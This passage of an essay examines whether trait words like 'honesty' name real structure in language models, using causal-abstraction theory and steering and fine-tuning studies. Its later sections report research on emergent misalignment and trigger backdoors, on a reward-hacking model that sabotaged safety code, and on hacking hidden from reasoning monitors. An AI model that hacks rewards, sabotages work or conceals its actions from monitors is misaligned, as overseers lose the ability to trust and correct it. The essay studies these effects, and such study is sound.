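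The sycophancy result shows that the conditions that made a model more sycophantic in one conversation didn't do so in another. It doesn't rule out a stable overall rate of sycophancy, because correlations across conditions within a model can't detect one. A model could still be sycophantic 40% of the time in both conversations, and people usually mean a stable rate like this when they call one model more sycophantic than another.

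In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) compare levels instead. They gave 14 models a standard Big Five questionnaire and 11 short scenarios in which the model makes a decision and explains it. They used only scenarios in which people's decisions had correlated with their own questionnaire scores. An AI judge converted each decision into a trait score from 1 to 5, which the researchers adjusted to match the distribution of human scores. They measured inconsistency as the average squared difference between the questionnaire score and the decision score across the five traits.

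People had a gap of 0.445, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. Among the Qwen3 models, the gap rose from 0.234 for one with 8 billion parameters to 1.541 (a typical difference of about one and a quarter points) for one with 235 billion. A smaller Qwen3 model had a gap of only 0.189, but its self-descriptions and decisions both stayed near the middle of the scale, so they matched without showing much of a personality. Most models, including some with large gaps, described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions suggested.

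Self-reports can still be useful for prediction when the gap is large. If every model understated its neuroticism by exactly one point, the gap would be large, but adding a point would correct it. The reports are unhelpful only if the error varies unpredictably across models or situations. To check this, researchers would have to estimate the correction on some models and scenarios and then test it on others.

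## Intervention: whether changing a trait has one effect

A score can predict an outcome without giving anyone a way to change it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up won't prevent the storm. An honesty score that predicts well is enough for someone choosing between two models. But a developer who wants to make a model more honest has to know what raising the score would do, and whether the effect depends on how it is raised.

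Many philosophers explain this difference with an interventionist account of cause, which Franklin-Hall (2014) sketches in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. On this account, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, a possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. Tickling causes laughter because more tickling produces more laughter, at least in people who aren't furious or comatose. Moving the barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

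The account allows X to be anything that can take at least two values, including a neuron's activation, the price of bread and a model's honesty. So honesty can easily count as a cause of something. Defenders of trait words need to show more, because the features underlying the trait are causes too.

### Red or scarlet?

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo gave an influential example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Saying that it pecked because the target was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would not have pecked at a crimson one. It seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red. Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect, since it includes the detail that mattered and omits the rest.

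The philosopher James Woodward adapted this idea to interventions. In his 2010 version, a good description of a cause gives accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and doesn't distinguish between states of the cause that lead to the same effect. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails the first requirement, because the pigeon would also peck at some targets that aren't scarlet. A list of every shade fails the second, because the pigeon treats all reds alike.

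One could defend trait words in the same way. Suppose a model invents a clinical trial, and any of a dozen features could have caused this. Naming the one that happened to be active would be like saying "scarlet", and calling the model dishonest would be like saying "red".

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality can't support this preference. An explanation also has to specify the alternative, and "scarlet rather than cyan" satisfies both of Woodward's requirements. Switching from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and each colour leads to a different result. We can do the same for any effect by pairing the exact state that occurred with another exact state that would have changed the outcome.

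Defenders could reply that the description should cover every way in which the effect might or might not have come about. "Red or not red" would then beat "scarlet or cyan", but a much worse description that lists unrelated causes would beat both. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, so the best explanation would be that it saw red *or* got food *or* felt a tickle *or* received a shock. Franklin-Hall points out that ecologists explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, without adding "or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

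Requiring the relationship to hold under many background conditions doesn't help either, because we can build the conditions into the cause. The cause then becomes "a red target in adequate light, or food with enough air circulating to carry the smell", and so on. This variable determines exactly when the pigeon will peck, but explains very little about why it pecked on a given day. A trait word could become equally uninformative. If "dishonest" means "in any state that leads to misleading answers", dishonesty will always cause misleading answers, whatever the model is like.

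*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* surveys several replies. Some philosophers weigh proportionality against naturalness, the degree to which a description follows real divisions in the world. Others want the different ways of producing the effect to resemble one another. Woodward instead appeals to scientists' rules for choosing variables. Scientists use separate variables for things that work through distinct pathways and that someone can change independently, so the red target and the food shouldn't share a variable.

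Woodward's rule resolves the pigeon case, but it also counts against some trait words. Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer a model's flattery with little effect on its agreement with false claims, and vice versa. By this rule, an explanation of the model's behavior should treat flattery and agreement as separate variables and use "sycophantic" at most as a heading for the two.

### When the details stop mattering

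Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, responded to these criticisms with a new version of proportionality that drops the ban on irrelevant detail. Other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that represents more of what the effect depends on. Suppose a light has an on-off switch and a dial with ten positions, five of which turn it on. Under the old version, the switch was preferable, because moving the dial between some positions makes no difference to the light. Under the new one, the switch and the dial are equally good, since each gives complete control of the light.

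The revised standard thus allows coarse descriptions without requiring them. To say when they are good enough, Woodward introduced the notion of conditional irrelevance, which he spells out in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023). Write U for a coarse variable, L for the details beneath it and E for the effect. The details are irrelevant to E, conditional on U, if two things are true:

- Interventions on U can change E, and so can interventions on L.
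- Once U has a certain value, further interventions on L that leave U at that value don't change E.

In symbols, the second condition is that for any two detailed states l and l′ that give U the same value,

P(E | do(l)) = P(E | do(l′))

where "do" means that someone sets the details instead of just observing them. This is a causal version of screening off, because it concerns *changing* the details instead of learning them.

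Fluids come close to meeting this condition. If a fluid's pressure, density and velocity stay the same, rearranging its molecules makes no difference to most of its large-scale behaviour. But the forces between the molecules affect how viscous the fluid is, so Woodward treats a coarse description's independence from finer detail as a matter of degree. That independence also depends on the effect being explained. The classical statistical theory of dilute gases explains many of their properties but predicts the wrong specific heats, and correcting these requires quantum mechanics.

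Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, compares this partial independence to that of a self-governing region which still relies on the national government for money or trade agreements. Without quantum mechanics, atoms would not be stable, so there would be no animals for ecologists to study. Yet the revolution in physics that began in 1905 hardly affected ecology. Robertson argues that this is because the details of physics, though relevant to ecology, become irrelevant once we hold the ecological facts fixed.

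A trait word such as "honesty" could work the same way. The features that produce a model's honesty affect what the model does. But if "honesty" meets Woodward's condition, two equally honest models will have the same effect on their users, even if different features make them honest.

### What happens if we lower cholesterol?

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show how a coarse variable can fail this test. In their invented example, total cholesterol depends on two components. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL helps prevent it. Each component is either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. They consider two versions of the example, with different probabilities of heart disease:

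| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first version, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. About 61% of those with medium total cholesterol then have heart disease, compared with 48% of the whole population. A doctor who knows only a patient's total can therefore make a useful prediction.

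But setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on risk, because the effect depends on how the doctor does it. If she does it with high HDL and low LDL, the risk will be 10%. With low HDL and high LDL, it will be 80%. The first figure is far below the population's risk and the second is far above it, and neither is the 61% she would expect from observing people.

A randomised trial wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If every patient in the treatment group took a drug that worked through HDL, the trial would find a risk of 10%. Its results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call the single figure misleading. They would accept an answer that gives both figures, one that assigns probabilities to the two ways of changing total cholesterol, or "can't tell".

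The probabilities are hard to assign. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) explains that setting a coarse variable means setting the details to one of the states that match it. To calculate the effect, we need to know how likely the intervention is to produce each of those states. The paper cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who concluded that precise values for such probabilities depend on ad hoc assumptions. We could measure how often an actual drug works through each component, but we would then be learning about the drug rather than about total cholesterol.

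In the second version, both routes to medium cholesterol give a 30% risk of heart disease, so changing total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL, so the same change has an indefinite effect on that disease.

The second version requires the two middle rows of the table to match exactly. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such matches don't happen by chance, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax this assumption to allow for them. Real traits are unlikely to match exactly, so a useful test needs a stated limit on how large the difference can be.

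### An honesty score with two parts

The same problem can arise for a trait. Let a be how reliably a model avoids inventing sources and b how reliably it admits its own errors, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its honesty score is their average, (a + b)/2. The outcome is the share of its reports that a reader can safely rely on. Raising the score by 0.1 means raising the sum of a and b by 0.2, and there are many ways to do that. The table shows how the outcome changes under two assumptions about what it depends on:

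| How the score rises by 0.1 | Outcome depends on 0.6a | Outcome depends on 0.3a + 0.3b |
|---|---|---|
| a rises by 0.2 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| a and b each rise by 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| b rises by 0.2 | 0 | +0.06 |
| b rises by 0.3 and a falls by 0.1 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

If only invented sources matter, raising honesty by 0.1 has no single effect. The effect can be large, zero or even negative, depending on how the developer changed the model. If both parts matter equally, the effect is always 0.06, and we can predict it without knowing which change the developer made.

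In the second row, the outcome is the same under both assumptions. A developer whose only method improves both parts equally would see a gain of 0.06 each time and might conclude that honesty has a single effect. To find out whether it does, she would need at least two methods that raise the score in different ways.

More generally, if the outcome depends on pa + qb, the average has a definite effect only when p = q. For any one outcome that is a weighted sum like this, we can choose weights that give the score a definite effect. If the outcome depends on a alone, for example, we can define honesty as a. A definite effect on one such outcome therefore proves little. The test becomes informative when the same score has to work for several outcomes. If the reliability of reports depends only on a, and a user's ability to correct mistakes depends only on b, no single score has a definite effect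 on both. The developer then needs two scores, which means splitting "honesty" into two traits.

The sycophancy experiments by Baez and colleagues come close to this test because they changed models using two different steering directions. In Gemma, the two directions had nearly the same effects, so it hardly matters which one a developer uses. In Llama, the effects depended on the direction, so the instruction "make Llama less sycophantic" is ambiguous unless it specifies which direction to use. However, these results concern only sycophantic behaviour itself, not its further effects on users.

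### How much can a coarse cause offer?

Even a trait that passes the test gives no more control than its parts. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, use information theory to show why. They distinguish two measures:

proportionality = I / H(cause, effect)

specificity = I / H(effect)

Here I is the number of bits by which setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect, H(effect) is the uncertainty about the effect beforehand, and H(cause, effect) is the uncertainty about the two together. Specificity measures how much control the cause gives over the effect, and proportionality also accounts for irrelevant detail in the cause.

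Suppose the pigeon sees scarlet, crimson, blue and green targets equally often. There is then 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it pecks. Knowing whether the target is red removes that uncertainty, and so does knowing the exact colour, so both have a specificity of 1. But the exact colour carries 2 bits, only one of which is relevant to pecking, so its proportionality is 1/2, while that of "red or not red" is 1.

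Coarse causes can therefore be more proportional than fine ones, but Gebharter and Eronen prove that they can never be more specific. The data-processing inequality applies here too, because a coarse cause influences its effect only through the fine one. In one of their examples, the coarse cause is slightly more proportional than the fine one, but its specificity is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the fine one.

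They conclude that a coarse explanation can at best be as good as a detailed one at answering questions about what would happen if things were different. The two are equally good when the details are conditionally irrelevant, which they suspect is uncommon. For example, if a mental state leads to another with a probability of 0.70 when one brain state realises it and 0.69 when another does, the detailed explanation is better. Small differences of this kind are probably everywhere in something as complex as a brain, and the same is likely true of a language model.

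This rules out the strongest possible claim for trait words, that they give control over behaviour that features can't. But most of the practical case for them still stands. Gebharter and Eronen deliberately set aside practical advantages, such as being easier to calculate with or applying to more cases. The difference between 0.70 and 0.69 is also tiny by their own standard. If the two brain states are equally common, learning which one is present provides less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the effect.

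Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, argue that people often have good reason to ignore such differences. They call this lossy compression, as when a photo file discards detail that nobody will notice. If smoking Marlboro cigarettes carried a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking other brands, a variable that included the brand would be better by Woodward's standard. But someone who wants to avoid cancer could sensibly ignore the brand, because the best decision is not to smoke.

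Kinney had earlier proposed judging whether a loss is acceptable by how much a person would pay, before making a decision, to learn which intervention took place. If they would pay no more for the detailed answer than for the coarse one, the coarse variable is good enough for that decision. Suppose a newspaper will use a model only if it misleads readers in fewer than 5% of its answers. Raising the model's honesty score to a certain level reduces that rate to 2% if done one way and 3% if done another. The editor would use the model in either case, so she has no reason to pay to learn which method was used. If the rates were 2% and 9%, her decision would depend on the method, so she would have a reason to pay.

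Woodward replied that he had been thinking of cases with almost no loss. Temperature and pressure, for example, contain nearly everything about a gas's molecules that matters to its other thermodynamic properties. He agrees that people often accept some loss in return for other advantages, but doubts that there is one correct way to weigh the two. How much loss any test of a trait word should allow is therefore partly a practical choice. Researchers can still set the limit before they see the results and say whose decisions it is meant to serve.

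### Swapping states inside a network

The examples so far assume that we know the details and how they combine. Researchers have developed a way to directly test a proposed coarse description of a neural network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does.

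A simple hypothesis is that the network checks whether the first two objects match, then whether the other two match, and then compares the answers. This gives a coarse model with two intermediate variables, one for each pair. The researchers also need a map from the network's internal states to the values of these variables.

To test the hypothesis, researchers swap states between inputs, as in Millière's test with singular and plural subjects. Suppose the network first sees two diamonds and two stars. Both pairs match, so it answers yes. It then sees a diamond with a circle and a star with a moon. Neither pair matches, so it answers yes again. The researchers repeat the first run, but replace the state that supposedly represents the first pair with the corresponding state from the second run. According to the coarse model, the first pair now counts as different and the second as the same,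 so the network should answer no. Neither original run gave that answer, so the network can't have simply copied it.

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. The coarse model is a causal abstraction of the network if translating and intervening always agree:

translation of (network after the edit) = coarse model after the matching edit

In practice, researchers report the share of swaps for which the coarse model predicts the network's answer. The test includes a form of conditional irrelevance. A diamond paired with a circle and a star paired with a moon may produce quite different internal states, but both pairs count as "different", so inserting either state should have the same result.

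When researchers tried this on a trained network, they couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to the two variables. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions instead of neurons. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a modest adjustment. Much research on language models also assumes that such variables correspond to directions.

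They also discuss networks that fit a coarse model nearly but not perfectly. A more complicated model could include every exception, but the simpler one may predict more in new cases. The simpler model also lets us say that the network made a mistake, whereas under the more complicated one each mistake would count as correct behaviour.

A similar experiment could test whether fabricating information and hiding errors depend on one variable. Researchers would take the relevant state from a conversation where a model invents a clinical trial and insert it into one where the model has noticed a wrong sum in its own table. If a single variable controls willingness to mislead, the model should become more likely to conceal the mistake. If it only starts inventing sources, the coarse description needs two variables.

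### Maps that fit anything

These tests depend on the map between internal states and coarse variables, which is why Millière wants it to be reasonably simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm can count as a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
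- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The second condition explains much of the result. If every input produces a distinct state, that state still contains all the information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can in effect identify which inputs went into a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce a state that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

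They also trained such maps in an experiment with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of small language models, using neural networks as flexible maps. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them. The maps also aligned it perfectly with models of every size before training, when the models had random weights and could do nothing useful.

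The results made more sense when the maps were restricted to rotations and similar linear changes. For the model with 410 million parameters, the fit was close to perfect only after full training, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task. Even flexible maps don't always succeed in practice. In the task with two pairs, one implausible algorithm, which copied the first object, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the maps they trained.

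Franklin-Hall's problem arises here too. She constructed a cause of pecking by grouping together every complete circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. A flexible map can likewise group whichever internal states produce the desired answers under one name. A variable for "dishonesty" found this way might predict the result of every swap without describing anything in the model.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks represent everything important linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because researchers may miss real structure if they use linear maps and will find structure everywhere if they use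 unrestricted ones.

Other proposals limit the map differently. Some earlier researchers faced a similar difficulty with probes, and responded by measuring how much a probe could memorise or by penalising its complexity. The same checks can apply to maps. Geiger and colleagues emphasise generalisation and prediction, which a map built to fit known cases may not provide. They also consider whether the operations a map requires on the network are natural enough to be meaningful. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under intervention doesn't show where in a network each concept is. It therefore requires each concept to have its own block of learned coordinates, so that changing the block corresponds to changing that concept alone.

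Researchers could combine several of these restrictions to test a trait word. They could choose a simple kind of map in advance, fit it on swaps between some kinds of dishonesty, and test it on swaps between other kinds. They could also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If "honesty" fits the untrained copy equally well, its fit to the trained model is no evidence that the word describes anything in that model.

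Passing all these tests would still show only that the model has a state that affects several behaviours in one run. A trait lasts across conversations, so a swap that ends with the run doesn't change it. To change the trait, developers have to make a lasting change to the model, usually by training it further to alter its weights.

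## Training: whether changing one behaviour changes the others

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a fairly small set of new examples, which changes its weights. This allows another test of trait words. Suppose researchers train a model to fabricate sources and don't train any other behaviour. If honesty is one thing in the model, the model should also start to hide more of its own errors. If "honesty" is only a name for a group of separate behaviours, the others should stay roughly the same.

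When researchers compare models, a general factor may only reflect developers' training practices. Fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which behaviour they trained and which they left alone.

A simple measure of the result is

spread = (change in the untrained behaviour − its change after control training) / change in the trained behaviour

Suppose training a model to fabricate raises its fabrication rate from 10% to 60% and its rate of hiding errors from 10% to 35%. A copy trained on equally many harmless examples hides its errors 15% of the time, so fine-tuning itself accounts for 5 of the 25 points. The spread is the remaining 20 points divided by the 50-point rise in fabrication, or 0.4. The closer the spread is to 1 rather than 0, the better the result would fit a single trait rather than a list of separate behaviours.

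### Broad effects of narrow training

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it. They asked the fine-tuned model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended dangerous activities to the user, and others said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

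The researchers chose the eight questions partly because they drew striking replies. On a larger set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, so the spread was about 0.25 on the eight questions and below 0.1 on the larger set.

A control model trained on secure code stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. A second control was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. It almost never gave misaligned answers either. The original model apparently generalised from what its examples implied about the assistant, such as a willingness to harm the user in secret, rather than from the insecure code itself.

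Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions far more often with the trigger than without it, when the rate was below 0.1%. This model has no global trait by Doris's standard, because its behaviour isn't consistent across situations. But the trigger switched many kinds of bad behaviour on and off together.

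In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues soon found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, so it is unlikely that the training had simply damaged them. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In a companion paper, the same group took a direction from the activations of one misaligned model and removed it from models trained on other data, which made those models much less misaligned too. Different kinds of bad advice had therefore led to a similar internal change.

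### A toxic persona and three vectors

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, listed the features that had become more active, then steered the model with each one. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several other features contributed, including some for sarcasm.

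The share of wrong training answers needed to produce misalignment ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the area. Good behaviour also spread. Further training on as few as 120 good examples brought a misaligned model back to normal, even when the examples came from a different area than the one in which it had learned to misbehave. This is strong evidence that the behaviours have a common cause, which supports the use of trait words. But the ease of the repair also suggests that the model's usual character was still available after the training and had not been replaced.

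*Persona Vectors*, published in the same year by Runjin Chen and colleagues in a project with Anthropic, starts from a trait word and a short description of the trait. A language model uses these to write pairs of instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions that might reveal it. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations with and without the trait, as in the sycophancy experiments.

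Chen and colleagues computed vectors for "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucination" (making up facts) in a Qwen model and a Llama model. They fine-tuned the models on many datasets, some written to bring out one of the three traits and others containing ordinary mistakes in medicine, mathematics or code. For each dataset, they measured how far training had moved the model's activations along a trait's vector and how strongly the model showed that trait afterwards. The correlations between these two measurements ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

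They also checked how well movement along one trait's vector predicted a different trait, and found correlations from 0.34 to 0.86. If the three words referred to a single thing, another trait's vector should have predicted a trait as well as its own vector did. The correlations should have been near zero if the words referred to unconnected things and the datasets didn't tend to teach several traits at once. The results fall between these two cases: the words describe different changes, but training that changes one trait often changes some of the others too.

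The existence of a persona vector is weaker evidence that a trait word describes something in the model than the vector's ability to predict the effect of new training data. The procedure will return a direction for nearly any trait someone can describe, including a made-up one such as "dishonest or bad at French". Only the later prediction tests could have produced evidence that the word describes nothing in the model.

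### When narrow training stays narrow

Anna Soligo and colleagues asked in 2026 whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. Their paper's title gives the answer: *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not produce a narrow model. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for any change outside medicine:

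total loss = loss on the medical examples + β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's, here on texts about other subjects. The researchers choose the weight β of this penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave dangerous medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general misalignment.

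The proposed explanation is that a general change in behaviour is easier for the model to learn than one limited to medicine. The general solution fits the medical examples about as well as the narrow one, requires a smaller change to the weights, and is harmed less by small random disturbances to them. This resembles the argument from compression, with the size of the weight change in place of the number of bits. But the narrow solution exists, so the behaviours are separable in principle, and someone who applies Woodward's rule about variables strictly could treat them as distinct.

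How far a behaviour spreads depends on the meaning of the training examples as well as on the penalty. In late 2025 Anthropic reported on a model that learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended. The model went on to misbehave in other ways, and in 12% of tests it sabotaged code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that such hacks were acceptable, it hacked just as often, but its misbehaviour in other areas fell by 75% to 90%. As with the computer security class, the same behaviour spread much less when it was no longer a breach of trust.

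Training can also spread a behaviour through data unrelated to it in meaning, so behaviours that change together do not always share a trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a fondness for owls through ten generations of models. The first teacher learned it from text about owls, but every later model trained only on numbers. In the first generation trained on numbers, 55.6% of test replies still matched a screen for owl-related words, compared with none of 300 replies from the original model. By the tenth generation the figure was 21.1%. The numbers carried traces of the model that wrote them, which a student that starts from the same weights can pick up, so the result is not evidence that liking owls and writing numbers belong to one trait.

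Hidden transfer doesn't explain emergent misalignment well, because the insecure code came from a Claude model, and such transfer usually fails when teacher and student start from different models. It could still affect a test on honesty, so who wrote the training examples is worth checking. The owl experiment also measured the preference with a probe. Relative to the original teacher, the probe's reading was still between 0.47 and 0.58 in the tenth generation, depending on the layer, and it was positive on every prompt. The preference had faded faster in the replies than in the probe's readings, so a researcher who read only the replies would have underestimated how much of it remained.

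### Evil, misaligned or dishonest?

Something spreads from the trained behaviour to others, but it isn't obvious which word describes it correctly. Three candidate words imply different predictions about the model trained on insecure code.

"Dishonest" fits the training examples, in which the assistant conceals a flaw from someone who relies on its help. If training made the model more dishonest in general, we would expect more false statements in other areas, and Betley and colleagues found that the trained model gave more false answers to factual questions than the original. But general dishonesty would give us no reason to expect praise for dictators or plans to enslave humanity, which were among the most striking results.

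The word "evil" predicts those answers, but it also predicts that the insecure-code model would gladly help with harmful requests, and the model mostly didn't. Betley and colleagues compared it with a model trained to comply with such requests, and the insecure-code model refused far more of them. An evil character could have reasons to refuse, but if "evil" fits both helping and refusing, it doesn't predict very much.

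"Misaligned" covers all the findings because it covers nearly everything people don't want from a model. A word this broad predicts that some other behaviour will get worse, but not which one or by how much.

The toxic persona feature suggests that "evil" is a closer description than "dishonest", because the model sometimes answers as a malicious character would. This explains the low rates, since the model answers this way only a minority of the time, and the mixture of lying, hostility and bad advice, which go together in fictional villains. A model that fabricates more after such training may do so because villains lie, in which case "honest" would have no more of a separate role than "kind" or "law-abiding". Testing this would require training data that are dishonest but harmless, such as invented citations for trivial facts. If the model then hid its errors more often but was no more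 hostile than before, the result would favour "dishonest" over the broader words.

### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Training can also make one behaviour less common while a related one becomes more common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

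These percentages measure different things. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and that the 26% rise in signs of hacking reflects an equal rise in hacks:

| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, silent hacks became about four times as common, while the number of hacks the model openly mentioned fell by only a tenth. The 61% figure is based on word counts, so the model may also have discussed many hacks more briefly.

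A developer who judged the model by what it admitted in its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. Cheating and admitting to it are therefore poor substitutes for each other as measures of honesty. In a comparable run at Google, the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned the penalty, and the model's talk of hacking stayed about constant. The model therefore probably stopped mentioning hacking because of the pressure on its reasoning.

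The result is weaker evidence against using the word "dishonest" than it first appears. The model cheated more and admitted less, and someone could fairly call both changes dishonest. Silence was also trained, because a hack was more likely to escape the penalty if the reasoning didn't mention it. It is debatable, too, whether a model conceals anything by leaving it out of reasoning that it doesn't address to a user. The run was small and was not part of training a production model. Still, it shows that training can change how much a model discloses without making it cheat less.

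Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent hacks the monitors missed. The detected and undetected hacks must therefore have depended partly on the same parameters, even though a penalty can reduce the first kind and encourage the second. How reducing detected hacks affects undetected ones thus depends on the method used.

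### Why reinforcement learning spreads some traits

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for describing the responsible training pressures quantitatively. Most previous arguments about these pressures have been qualitative.

The basic idea of selection is easiest to see in a case much simpler than a real model. Suppose a model either shows a trait in an attempt, with probability p, or doesn't. Let r₁ be the average reward with the trait and r₀ the average reward without it. A small step of the simplest kind of reinforcement learning then changes the log-odds of the trait in proportion to

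p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Training makes a trait more common if attempts that show it receive higher reward on average, even if the trait isn't the reason for the higher reward. If a model boasts whenever it solves a problem cleverly, and clever solutions receive higher reward, boasting will become more common too. The factor p(1 − p) also means that a very rare trait spreads slowly at first, even if attempts that show it receive much higher reward.

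Variety in the training matters because some traits help in many environments and others in only one. If all 1,000 updates come from a single environment, they reinforce a trick that works only there as much as they reinforce a general strategy. If the updates are split equally among 100 environments, only 10 reinforce each local trick, while all 1,000 still reinforce the general strategy. The framework therefore predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and supplying it.

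*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a separate toy model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the training environments are varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety required grows roughly as a power of how rare the reasoning was at the start. However, usefulness in many environments can't define reward-seeking, because arithmetic is useful in many environments too.

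If this account is right, the behaviours that reinforcement learning changes together may not be the ones that everyday trait words group together. A reward-seeking model would tell the truth where its grader could check the facts and might mislead where it couldn't. "Reward-seeking" would describe its behaviour more consistently than "honest", which would give researchers a reason to redraw the category, as biologists did with fish.

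The evidence that training makes models reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader preferred one thing and its users or some other authority preferred another. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same with released versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, so the Olmo result doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does show that the use of reinforcement learning isn't enough to assume a model is reward-seeking.

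### Characters made from descriptions

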